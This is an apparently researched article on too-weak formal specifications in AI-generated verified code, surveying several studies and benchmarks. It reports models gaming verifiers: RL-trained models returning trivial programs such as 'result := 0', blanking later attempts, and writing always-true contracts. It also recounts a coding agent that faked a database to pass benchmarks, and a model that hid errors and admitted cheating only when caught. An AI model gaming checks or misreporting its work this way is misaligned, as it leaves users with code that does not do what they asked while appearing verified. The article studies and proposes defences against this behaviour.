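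Binary search can also have more than one correct result when a number occurs more than once. In a test by Faria and colleagues, the function searches for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6], and the test accepts index 1 or 2. Their code examines the middle of the array first and returns 2. A contract that required the first occurrence would reject this code, although the description requires only an index where the number occurs.

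Silva and colleagues would call both contracts weak, but they acknowledge that weakness indicates a fault only when the task has a single intended answer. Even a contract that allows only one output can be wrong. One in their data required a different result from the one the task described.

A better aim is a contract that allows exactly the outputs the user would accept. If W(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for an input x and A(x) is the set the contract allows, the two should be equal for every input the user cares about. The contract is too weak if A(x) includes outputs that are not in W(x), and too strong if it leaves out any that are. The verifier checks outputs only against A(x), and users often can't say whether an output belongs in W(x) until they see it.

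Occasionally, a trivial program passes and no extra postcondition can properly exclude it. The theorem about lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, would also hold for a pair of functions that both return their input. No lossless compressor could satisfy a postcondition that the compressed file is always shorter, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least one string of each length cannot shrink. Requiring a particular file format can still let a trivial program pass, since formats such as ZIP allow files to be stored uncompressed. The user wants ordinary files to become much smaller, which can be checked by compressing a sample of them and measuring the result.

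## What models do when rewarded for satisfying a weak postcondition

Even when a weak postcondition allows a trivial program, a model that has also read the user's request could still write the program the user wanted. Reinforcement learning can train the model to write the trivial program instead. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is an appealing source of rewards because it checks code automatically, but if the contract is too weak, a trivial program earns the full reward.

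### Training a model on Dafny tasks

Max Tan ran into this problem in his master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark that originally came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. He used 618 tasks for training and kept 265 for validation, which measures performance on tasks outside the training set. Each prompt contained the task in prose, the formal contract, any helper functions and an empty method for the model to fill in. The reward was:

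- 1.0 if the program compiled and verified
- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify
- 0 otherwise, including when the model changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or used an escape hatch such as `assume false`

Before training, the average validation reward was 0.022. It peaked at 0.581 after 430 steps, then fell to 0.539 by the end of the run. Because programs earned partial credit for compiling, an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of them verified.

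Tan read the model's outputs for five validation tasks, logged at regular intervals during training. Most of the programs that verified were very short, and over time the model settled on nearly the same text for each task. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`, and the model's program was the single statement `result := 0`.

This contract has the same fault as the ladder contract, since its postcondition doesn't mention the inputs. The contract for another task, Farm-area, contained the answer. It defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, as a·b − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program just called the helper.

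Tan calls both of these "specification hacking", but they would affect a user very differently. The Farm-area program returns 551 for a farm of 20 by 30, which is correct as long as the formula is correct, whereas the Cowbell Packing program is useless.

Five tasks are far too few to estimate how often the model wrote trivial programs, or how much of the rise in reward came from them. APPS problems come with test cases, so running those tests on the verified programs would have given a rough count of the trivial ones.

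### How the training favours a trivial program

Tan used a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of programs, here eight, and each program's reward r becomes an "advantage":

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

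Suppose seven of the eight programs for Cowbell Packing are serious attempts that compile but don't verify, and the eighth is `result := 0`. The mean reward is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the trivial program has an advantage of about 2.6 and each serious attempt about −0.4. Some of the seven may be correct and lack only a loop invariant, but training still discourages them. If a serious attempt did verify, it would earn 1.0, the same as the trivial program, so the reward would not favour it.

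The method also learns nothing from a group in which every program gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. For a reward that is simply pass or fail, if each program passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For a hard task with p = 0.001, that chance is 0.8%. If a weak contract raises p to 0.2, the chance is 83%. A model that rarely completes a real proof therefore gets most of its early training signal from tasks that are easy or badly specified. Tan concludes that the choice of tasks is effectively part of the reward.

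### Strict success and hack rate

Tan defines two measures for separating genuine passes from cheating. A program is a strict success if it verifies, preserves the protected parts of the task, and contains no forbidden escape hatch. The protected parts are the signature, the types, the contract, and any clauses on termination or on what the method may modify. The hack rate is the share of verified programs that are not strict successes:

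hack rate = P(not a strict success | the program verifies)

These definitions cover a model that changes the task, but not one that exploits the task as written. `result := 0` is a strict success, so a model could give a trivial answer to every weakly specified task and still have a hack rate of zero. The reward has the same blind spot:

| Program | Reward | Strict success | Does what the prose asks |
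|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the postcondition, then returns 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Returns 0 for Cowbell Packing | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Calls the helper for Farm-area | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, if the formula is right |
| Correct algorithm with a missing loop invariant | 0.1 | No | Yes |

A low hack rate is still worth having, because it means the model left the contract alone. To find out whether the programs are useful, someone has to compare them with the prose, for example by running tests the model hasn't seen.

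### Training on filtered tasks

Tan responded by removing bad tasks. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in his copy of the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 for how faithful the specification was, how much of the answer it gave away, and how difficult the task was. He kept 1,149 tasks, 919 of them for training. He kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the others. The filter also dropped tasks for being too easy, so these percentages don't show how many tasks had weak contracts.

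On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The thesis's abstract describes the final figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but it is an average reward that includes the partial credit. A model whose programs always compiled but never verified would score 0.1, so the true pass rate at step 150 could have been close to zero.

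Tan then switched to a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and let it revise each program up to three times after seeing Dafny's error messages. The share of held-out tasks that it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. The abstract compares this 31.1% with the earlier 9.7%, but 5.4% is the better comparison because the model, the number of attempts and the measure all changed between the two runs.

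Even that improvement came almost entirely from better first attempts. In 320 logged validation runs, the model solved 90 tasks, 87 of them on the first attempt. In the training logs, when the first attempt failed, the model later replaced its code with an empty or nearly empty program 52.5% of the time. In one task, it wrote a sensible loop whose invariant Dafny could not prove, then left its remaining three attempts blank. One possible reason is that an empty program that compiles earns a reward of 0.1, the same as a serious program that narrowly fails verification.

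The reward in this run also shrank by a quarter with each extra attempt, so a program that verified on the third attempt earned 0.56. This encourages efficiency when the contract is good, but under a weak contract, a trivial program that verifies on the first attempt earns more than a real solution that verifies on the third.

Scores may have fallen after filtering because the filter removed many trivial passes, but the filter also selected for difficulty, which could also explain the drop. Tan acknowledges that his automatic checks for cheating cannot fully detect underspecified tasks. I would not treat the filtered results as proof that the trivial solutions were gone.

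### Models trained to write specifications

A model that receives finished code and has to write the contract can exploit a verifier too. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny programs. Their first reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that are always true, such as these from two of their outputs:

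```
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures |rpn| >= 0 ==> true
```

Another program searches a square grid for a princess, marked with a "p". The reference contract required the returned position to be inside the grid and contain a "p". The model trained on verification alone wrote a contract that required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's size, so a program that always returns (−1, −1) would pass.

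#### Comparing with a reference contract

Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward, which the model earns only if its contract is at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications, where "ref" marks the reference and "gen" the model's version:

```
pre_ref ⇒ pre_gen
pre_ref ⇒ (post_gen ⇒ post_ref)
```

The first check requires the model's contract to permit every input that the reference permits. The second requires the reference to allow every output that the model's contract allows for those inputs. `requires false` fails the first check, and `ensures true` fails the second unless the reference is itself trivial.

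On 512 held-out programs, the subset reward produced stronger contracts, though fewer of them verified:

| Model size | Verified, verification reward only | Verified, with subset reward | As strong as reference, verification reward only | As strong as reference, with subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| 3B | 85.2% | 75.0% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 14B | 92.6% | 85.9% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

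Anyone who looked only at the share that verified would have chosen the worse reward at every size.

The references limit how much this can achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for the training data, and the automatic check tested whether they verified, so some are probably weak too. A contract that matches a weak reference still gets the full score.

The princess example also shows how easily a reader can miss a gap in a contract. With the subset reward, the model wrote one clause requiring that there be no princess when both coordinates are −1, and another requiring that the position contain a princess when neither is. Yan and colleagues present this contract as strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed, neither clause applies to (−1, 0), so a program that always returns that pair satisfies both.

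#### Scoring a contract by the wrong outputs it rejects

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference with tests. It runs the program on some inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs, which a good contract should reject. The reward is 0.05 for output that contains usable Dafny, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the fraction of wrong outputs rejected.

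The example is a function that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the wrong output is 99. A contract that requires a non-empty array and a result no smaller than any element rejects only the 3, so its reward is 0.625. If the contract also requires the result to be in the array, it rejects 14 and 100 too, and the reward rises to 0.875. The reward reaches 1.0 only if the contract also covers the empty array.

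A contract such as `ensures true` or `requires false` earns no reward. Without that rule, a trivial contract would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious one that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. The model would have the same incentive as in Cowbell Packing.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 232 programs of a kind absent from the training data. With the 7B model, the share of wrong pairs rejected rose from 18.2% before reinforcement learning to 24.3% after it, while a reward in the style of Re:Form left it at 17.6%. The share of outputs that verified rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%. The abstract reports relative improvements of 50% and 26% when the model gets eight attempts, but these sound more impressive than they are, because most wrong pairs were still accepted and most outputs still failed to verify.

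Training a 1.5B model without parts of its reward showed why the reward needs both verification and tests. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that the model's contracts rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before training. The model had learned to write contracts that ruled out many outputs but made claims about the code that it could not prove.

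A graded score also rewards a model for improving a contract that is already stronger than the reference. In one example, a function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract restricted only the answer "found", so it rejected two of eight wrong pairs. The model with the Re:Form-style reward added the converse for the first item in the list, and its contract rejected five. That contract was stronger than the reference, so it already earned full credit, and improving it would not have raised the reward. With the graded reward, the model eventually found the full condition.

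#### When the code itself is wrong

Both methods judge a contract against the code, so they can teach a model to write contracts that match buggy behavior. If the code didn't do what the user wanted, a contract that correctly stated what the user wanted would fail verification, and the model would lose reward for writing it.

Yan and colleagues give two small examples of such contracts. They showed their trained model a faulty absolute value function and a faulty maximum function. The model wrote the contracts a user would expect, including that an absolute value is never negative, and Dafny rejected the code. This is useful for finding bugs, but the training reward would have counted both attempts as failures. An agent that writes contracts for existing code should therefore be free to report that a contract fails because the code is wrong.

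### A database that stopped storing data

Evidence from agents doing ordinary work is mostly anecdotal. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described in a talk. A coding agent made a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name, about six times faster. The new version passed the tests but no longer stored data. The agent had found a pattern in the test values, so its program calculated the expected answers instead of looking them up.

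Lorica uses two terms from Stoica and his colleagues to explain what went wrong. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. In this case, nobody had written that the database must store whatever value a user supplies. The model gap (meaning a model of the operating environment, not an AI model) is the difference between the conditions in testing and in real use. The benchmark used predictable values. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other, since a written requirement would have made no difference if the predictable benchmark had remained the only check.

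A formal postcondition could have closed both, because it applies to every value. It would require that after a program saves v under the key k, reading k returns v until something changes it. A program that computes its answer from k alone returns the same thing whether the user saved 1 or 2, so it cannot satisfy this postcondition. A property-based test with random values would almost certainly have caught such a program too.

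Vagabond Research's *AI Does Not Replace Developers. It Amplifies What They Lack* describes similar behaviour from a model asked to speed up a slow rewrite of the database SQLite. According to the author, the model cheated on durability, the guarantee that saved data survives a crash, and admitted it only when caught. It also filtered errors out of its benchmark results. This is one person's experiment and the database story is second-hand, so neither shows how common the behaviour is. But both combine speed, which is easy to measure, with a requirement that a benchmark can easily miss.

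### Whether a trivial solution is misconduct

Bursuc and colleagues, who built the vericoding benchmark, regard a trivial program that meets a weak contract as a correct answer to the wrong task. Tan uses the word "hacking" but partly agrees, writing that `result := 0` is valid under its contract and that the reward optimised exactly the specified objective.

A good argument for this view is that a contract is useful as an acceptance criterion because it settles in advance what counts as done. It may also leave things open on purpose, as when a search can return any matching position. If a model had to meet requirements missing from the contract, nobody could tell beforehand whether its work would pass. By this argument, a model given only `ensures result >= 0` has done nothing wrong by returning 0.

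The argument is much weaker when the model also has the request in prose, as it did in Tan's experiment. Anyone who understands the request can tell that a program that ignores its inputs doesn't fulfil it. If an agent hands over such a program and reports only that it passed verification, the user will probably believe the job is done. The agent could prevent this by adding one sentence to say that the contract permits a trivial program. An agent working for a user is therefore at fault if it doesn't mention the gap, even though its code meets the contract.

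It is harder to blame a model for what it does during training. In Tan's setup, a model that submitted `result := 0` got 1.0 whether or not it warned that the contract was weak, while a model that attempted the real task risked getting 0.1. The outputs are therefore good evidence about the reward but poor evidence about what a more capable model would do if a user asked it to point out problems. They also don't show whether a model trained this way would do the same in ordinary work.

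None of these three training experiments measured how often a model reports a weak contract. A direct test would give agents a prose request and a deliberately weakened contract, then count how many wrote the requested program, how many wrote a trivial one and disclosed it, and how many wrote a trivial one without comment. Running the test with and without an instruction to report gaps would show whether the instruction is enough to make agents report them.

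Until someone has good figures on this, users can at least allow an agent to finish by reporting that its contract is too weak. An unattended agent that may stop only when the verifier passes has little reason to report this. If it may also stop by submitting a trivial program that passes as evidence of the gap, the user can fix the contract before relying on the code.

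## How often written specifications are too weak

How often an agent would have reason to report a weak contract depends on who wrote it. The measured rate also depends heavily on the check used. In one set of specifications, 2% failed one check and 65% failed another.

### Faults in specifications that experts wrote

CLEVER, the Lean benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, has 161 short programming tasks, each with a prose description and a human-written reference specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications.

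Three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempted the tasks. Each agent first wrote its own specification from the prose, then tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's. If it concluded that no proof existed, it had to argue that one of the two specifications was wrong, preferably with a counterexample, or that both were reasonable readings. The final verdicts come from Claude's runs. Claude judged the benchmark's specification, or in one case a helper function behind it, to be wrong in 81 tasks, and at least one of the other two agents independently reached the same verdict in 77 of those. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted all of them.

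The faults fall into these groups (five specifications had two kinds):

| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | See below |
| Missing brackets | 12 | See below |
| "For all" includes impossible inputs | 7 | A list must have length n even when n is negative |
| Other Lean pitfalls | 16 | The first character of an empty string counts as "A", a vowel |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Picks the smallest prime instead of the largest |
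| Missing requirement or special case | 12 | A program that drops repeated elements passes |
| Extra requirement | 2 | The tolerance is too small for an answer rounded to two decimals |

In 48 of the 80 specifications, the author had probably understood the task and made a slip in Lean. One task is to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last elements is odd, and in descending order if it is even. In simplified form, the condition went wrong like this:

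```
(odd → ascending) ∧ (even → descending)      what the author meant
odd → ascending ∧ even → descending          without the brackets
odd → ((ascending ∧ even) → descending)      how Lean reads it
```

The last line can be false only if the sum is both odd and even, so it is true for every output, including that of a function that returns its input unchanged.

The other common mistake, writing `∧` instead of `→`, usually makes a specification too strong. For a program that computes the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p, a condition of the form `p > 0 ∧ result = 2ⁿ mod p` is false when p is 0, whatever the result, so no program can satisfy it for all inputs. With `→`, the condition would not apply when p is 0.

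Sosso and colleagues describe each fault in one line but do not classify the specifications as too weak or too strong. Going by those descriptions, about 31 of the 80 specifications accept a wrong result, about 23 reject correct results or cannot be satisfied, and the other 26 mostly demand something different from the request. One specification in the first group accepts a program that always returns −1, and another accepts one that always returns "YES".

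Trying to write verified code reveals only some of these faults. Claude still proved an implementation correct for 34 of the 81 flawed tasks. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks with a kind of fault that usually weakens a specification, and on 21 of the other 64.

Other collections have fewer known faults, but they have been checked less thoroughly. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had agents prove existing code correct and found 6 faulty entries among VERINA's 189, some with faults in the code. For *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) screened 762 reference contracts for Verus, reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and marked 36 as probably defective, about 5% of the total, which is best read as a minimum. The vericoding benchmark's figure of roughly 9% for specifications that are too weak also came from a small sample.

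### When a request has two defensible readings

CLEVER accepts a model's specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification. This can reject a reasonable specification when the request has more than one reasonable reading. For example, one task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. The reference allows them in any order, while the agents' specifications require the original order. For [5, −1, 3], the reference accepts both [5, 3] and [3, 5], but the agents' version accepts only [5, 3]. Both specifications are consistent with the request, but they are not equivalent, so the model gets no credit. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks in which the reference was sound but matched none of Claude's readings.

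Another of the 13 requires a function to return a root of a polynomial such as x³ + 2 as a rational number. This polynomial has no rational root, so no function can satisfy a specification that requires an exact root. The reference accepts an approximate root within a fixed tolerance, but the description doesn't mention a tolerance, so a model could only guess it.

With guidelines and worked examples in the prompt, Claude wrote a specification that counted as a reasonable reading of the task for 157 of the 161 tasks, but only 56 were provably equivalent to the reference. Flawed references explain much of the gap but not all of it, since on the 80 tasks with a sound reference, 76 specifications were reasonable readings and 56 were provably equivalent. Asking for several readings hardly helped. Claude wrote 290 candidates for 105 tasks, and 15 of them matched the reference.

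The figure of 157 is probably a little too high, because the agent itself judged whether its reading was reasonable, although the researchers inspected its arguments. Proving equivalence can also earn undeserved credit. CLEVER's theorem states that any function meeting one specification on every input also meets the other, and vice versa. If no function can meet either specification, the theorem is trivially true, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

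The models had less trouble with the proofs. On the 78 tasks with a sound reference and no other obstacle, GPT-5.4 wrote and verified a program for 92.3%, Claude for 89.7% and Kimi for 67.9%. When Claude wrote its own specifications from the prose, it produced a reasonable specification and a verified program for 96.2% of the 157 feasible tasks. By CLEVER's own standard, which requires a match with the reference, the best result was 59 of 161 tasks. In the original evaluation, older models with a ten-minute limit solved one.

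### Specifications that models write from a description

In 2025, the best model that Ye and colleagues tested on the VERINA benchmark wrote an acceptable specification for only about half of the tasks. VERINA checks whether a specification is too weak or too strong relative to a reference, by proof where possible but mostly by testing.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used no references in *Verus-SpecGym*. They had agents write a precondition and postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They then converted each specification into ordinary Rust code and ran it on an average of 234 tests per problem. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. A specification had to accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output.

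Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, so a larger budget might have raised the scores.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, 527 specifications compiled and 336 of those passed, a score of 57.8% over all 581 problems. Without the tests that a specification has to reject, the score would have been 76.6%. So nearly one specification in five accepted everything it should but also something it should not. Not all of these are too weak, because a precondition that accepts invalid inputs makes a specification too strong, and the overall score does not separate the two.

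In one problem, the program must split all the integers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition requires only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even, so for the range 3 to 6 it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. In another problem, the program must choose the best of several possible rectangles. The model wrote a helper function for comparing rectangles but never used it, so any possible rectangle passes. Gemini's elaborate postcondition for counting the grid points covered by a set of circles was instead too strict, and rejected the correct answer, 13, in a case with only two circles.

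These failures don't generally mean that the model misunderstood the problem. For 187 of the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a bad specification, Agarwal and colleagues could also test the model's ordinary Python code, which solved 153 of them. Chance also played a part, since over three runs the model wrote a passing specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems but all three times for only 34.8%.

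#### A model as judge

Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own 527 compiling specifications, given the problem statement and a few tests. It accepted 49 of the 191 bad ones and rejected 26 of the 336 good ones. Keeping only the specifications it approved would leave 359 and reduce the faulty share from 36% to 14%. The tests used to label the specifications may have missed other faulty ones.

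### Contracts that had already passed verification

*VerusEval* combined four systems for generating contracts with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, to write contracts and proofs for functions from 762 tasks. The Verus verifier accepted 7,081 usable results. *VerusEval* then checked each contract in three ways: whether its precondition was always false or its postcondition always true, whether it gave the right verdict on a set of tests, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract.

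Only 42.3% of the contracts Verus had accepted passed all three checks. Another 53.5% failed at least one, and for the rest a check did not finish. Many of these failures are doubtful, because one contract may imply another even when Verus fails to prove it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had firmer evidence of a fault, either a failed test or a proof that the contract was empty, for 44.7% of the contracts that failed, or about 24% of all those Verus had accepted.

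Only 1.4% of the accepted results had completely empty postconditions. A more typical weak contract, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

Verus proved that 69.4% of the contracts were at least as strong as the reference, but that only 55.2% were no stronger than it. These contracts therefore seem to be too strong more often than too weak. A model that writes a contract for existing code can describe exactly what that code does, even where the user would accept other behavior. Such a contract would reject other correct programs, but this probably matters less than weakness, because Verus had already accepted the program the contract was written for.

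The share of results that the verifier accepted was a poor guide to which system wrote better contracts. With GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's results and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But about 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

### Specifications that copy a fault in the code

The functions in *VerusEval* came with correct reference implementations, but code that an agent has just written may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the code is wrong, using 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received each program with the original problem, but no warning that the code was faulty, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a contract language for C. The verifier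 Frama-C then checked the program against the specification, which the program should fail to meet if the specification is faithful to the problem.

Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of 100 or more, but the code gives it only above 100. A specification that only requires the discount to be between 0% and 50% is too weak, because both the faulty code and correct code satisfy it. A specification that copies the fault requires a discount exactly when the order is above 100. It is too weak because it accepts the faulty code, and also too strong because it rejects correct code.

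| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Faulty code passed: specification copied the fault | Faulty code passed: specification merely too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 36 | 33 |
| Total | 1,730 | 111 | 74 |

When faulty code passed, the specification had copied the fault in 60% of cases, but the automatic rule behind these labels is questionable. It runs the faulty program with the specification as a run-time check, and labels the specification weak if it accepts at least 60% of the wrong results and rejects at most 10% of the correct ones. As described, the rule would also label an exact copy of the fault as weak, because the faulty program never violates it. The labels that people assigned are better evidence, and they give a similar result. Of the 75 specifications that people put in one of these two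 groups, they judged 48 to have followed the faulty code and 27 to be merely weak.

Copying the code also makes a proof easier, which may be part of the explanation. On 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications verified when the models had only the code, 18.5% when they had the code and the problem, and 9.3% when they had the problem and the function's signature. One program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition when it had only the code, and the proof was immediate. When it also had the problem, it wrote a specification that better captured what the user wanted, defining the count step by step as the problem does, but Frama-C could not prove that the formula agrees with that definition.

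When models were given both the problem and the code, 18.5% of attempts on correct programs passed verification, as did 6.8% of attempts on faulty ones. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that the code was correct by only about 2.7. The factor was 6.9 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Few of the faulty programs passed, even though, by the automatic labels, only about a quarter of them got a specification that was valid and matched the problem. Programs with nested loops almost never passed, whether they were correct or faulty. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so current agents would probably complete more of the proofs. More faulty code would then pass unless the specifications also became more faithful.

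#### When one agent writes the code and the contract

An agent that derives a contract from its own code can copy its own mistake into the contract. It is safer to write the precondition and postcondition from the request before any code exists, have the user approve them, and lock them. The agent can add loop invariants later, since they depend on the code.

Telling a model to think in that order does little by itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models work out the expected conditions from the problem alone, then write the specification with the code in view. Across all three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Several rounds of feedback from the verifier and a model judge raised it to 799, although GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. The models could still revise those conditions after seeing the faulty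 code, which a locked contract prevents.

### Why the rates differ

These results look inconsistent until one compares what the author could see and how strict the check was:

| Specifications | Code the author saw | Check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER's references | Not reported | Agents' arguments, confirmed by CLEVER's authors | 50% |
| Claude's versions for CLEVER | None | Whether the reading is reasonable | 2% |
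| The same | None | Proof of equivalence to the reference | 65% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in *Verus-SpecGym*, if they compiled | None | Tests, including hacks | 36% |
| *VerusEval*, if Verus accepted them | Function to be specified | Tests | 24% |
| The same | Function to be specified | Tests, emptiness and comparison with the reference | 54% |
| C specifications with valid syntax | Faulty | Verifier and tests | 32%, with another 29% unclear |

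The strictness of the check makes the largest visible difference to the rate. For the same specifications, it moved the rate from 2% to 65% in one study and from 24% to 54% in another. CLEVER's references show the same effect. Before the audit, Yueyang Feng and colleagues had tested the 161 references with generated inputs and flagged 18, of which 16 had postconditions that were too weak. Tests tend to underestimate the rate because they cover only some inputs. Checking equivalence to a reference overestimates it wherever the reference is wrong or the request is ambiguous.

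Access to the code can raise or lower the rate of weak specifications. Correct code helps a model write a contract that verifies. In the experiment by Faria and colleagues, which provided correct code, 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs verified, the most favourable figure in this area. Those contracts could agree with the experiment's test cases and still leave the behaviour on other inputs unspecified, so the remaining 1.8% is not an estimate of how many were faulty. If the code is faulty, the model may copy the fault into the contract.

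Harder tasks also produce more bad specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Gemini's success rate fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 73% to 27%. CLEVER's tasks are small exercises, which helps explain why Claude did so well on them. SWE-PROOF uses real bug reports, where the intended behaviour is spread across an issue and an existing project, and its auditors judged 42.5% of an agent's own specifications unfaithful.

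## How to test a specification before giving it to an agent

With fault rates this high, a specification needs its own tests before an agent works against it. These tests check whether it accepts outputs or programs known to be right and rejects those known to be wrong.

The contract for `Max`, the method that finds the largest number in a non-empty list, makes a good test case. Suppose its author required the result to be at least as large as every element but left out the second postcondition, that the result be one of the elements:

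```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
```

This one-clause contract is too weak. For [3, 7, 5] it accepts 7, but also 8 and every larger number.

### Known right and wrong outputs

The simplest way to test a contract is to take an input whose right answer is known and check which answers the contract accepts. If it rejects the right answer, either the contract is too strong or the example is wrong. If the contract accepts a wrong answer, it is too weak.

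Madeline Endres and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two measures for postconditions in ordinary programming languages. A postcondition was correct if a reference program satisfied it on every test. A language model wrote buggy versions of that program, and the postcondition's completeness was its ability to reject them. Both measures require a correct program and a postcondition that can be run, which excludes any with a `forall` or `exists` over infinitely many values.

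Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, removed both requirements by using only pairs of inputs and outputs. For each test, his script writes a Dafny method that only returns the expected output, and Dafny tries to verify it against the contract. The script then changes the output in up to five ways, such as dropping an element from a list or adding a small number to an integer. The contract's completeness is the fraction of changed outputs that fail to verify.

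One example is a method that finds the elements two arrays share. Its contract, written by GPT-4 and labelled strong in the dataset, required every element of the result to be in both arrays and no element to appear twice. It did not require the result to include all the shared elements, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. The contract rejected [6] but accepted the incomplete answers [4] and [5], and it scored 0.6.

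Lahiri applied the measure to 64 contracts. With a few exceptions, those people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One exception was a contract for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Like the one-clause contract for `Max`, it only required the result to be at least as large as every candidate value. The check also exposed errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

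Faria and colleagues put the expected output in an assertion after a call. For `Max`, such a test would be:

```
method TestMax() {
  var m := Max([3, 7, 5]);
  assert m == 7;
}
```

Dafny ignores the body of `Max` here, so it can prove that m is 7 only if the contract excludes every other number. This means one assertion covers all the wrong outputs for that input. The one-clause contract fails this test. A failure can also mean that Dafny needs a hint, such as an extra assertion that the second element is 7. The test file for binary search also lists assertions that should fail, because a contract that let Dafny prove them would be too strong. One example is the assertion that a search for a repeated number returns one particular position.

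In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026) state that, across a whole set of inputs, a postcondition should accept every intended output and reject every unintended one. Their tool works in Lean, where proving even simple examples took a lot of work, so it instead tests whether each example's input meets the precondition, whether the expected output meets the postcondition, and whether any other output does too. To find such outputs, it tries random values and small changes to the expected output. In one draft contract, a function had to report whether an array was a rotated version of a sorted array, but the postcondition restricted only the answer "true". For [1, 2, 3], the search found that "false" also passed. A program that always returned "false" would therefore have met the postcondition.

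The measure from Endres and colleagues requires a correct program and faulty copies of it, while those from Lahiri and from Feng and colleagues require only examples. But examples test a specification only on the inputs someone chose. Three of the specifications that Feng and colleagues generated for VERINA were wrong because they imposed extra restrictions in edge cases. The same model had written the specifications and the tests, and all the tests happened to satisfy those restrictions. Some of the examples should therefore come from the person who wants the function.

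### The faulty earlier version

When an agent has to fix a bug, the new contract can be tested on the old code, which must fail verification. If the old code passes, the contract doesn't cover the bug, and the agent could satisfy it without changing anything.

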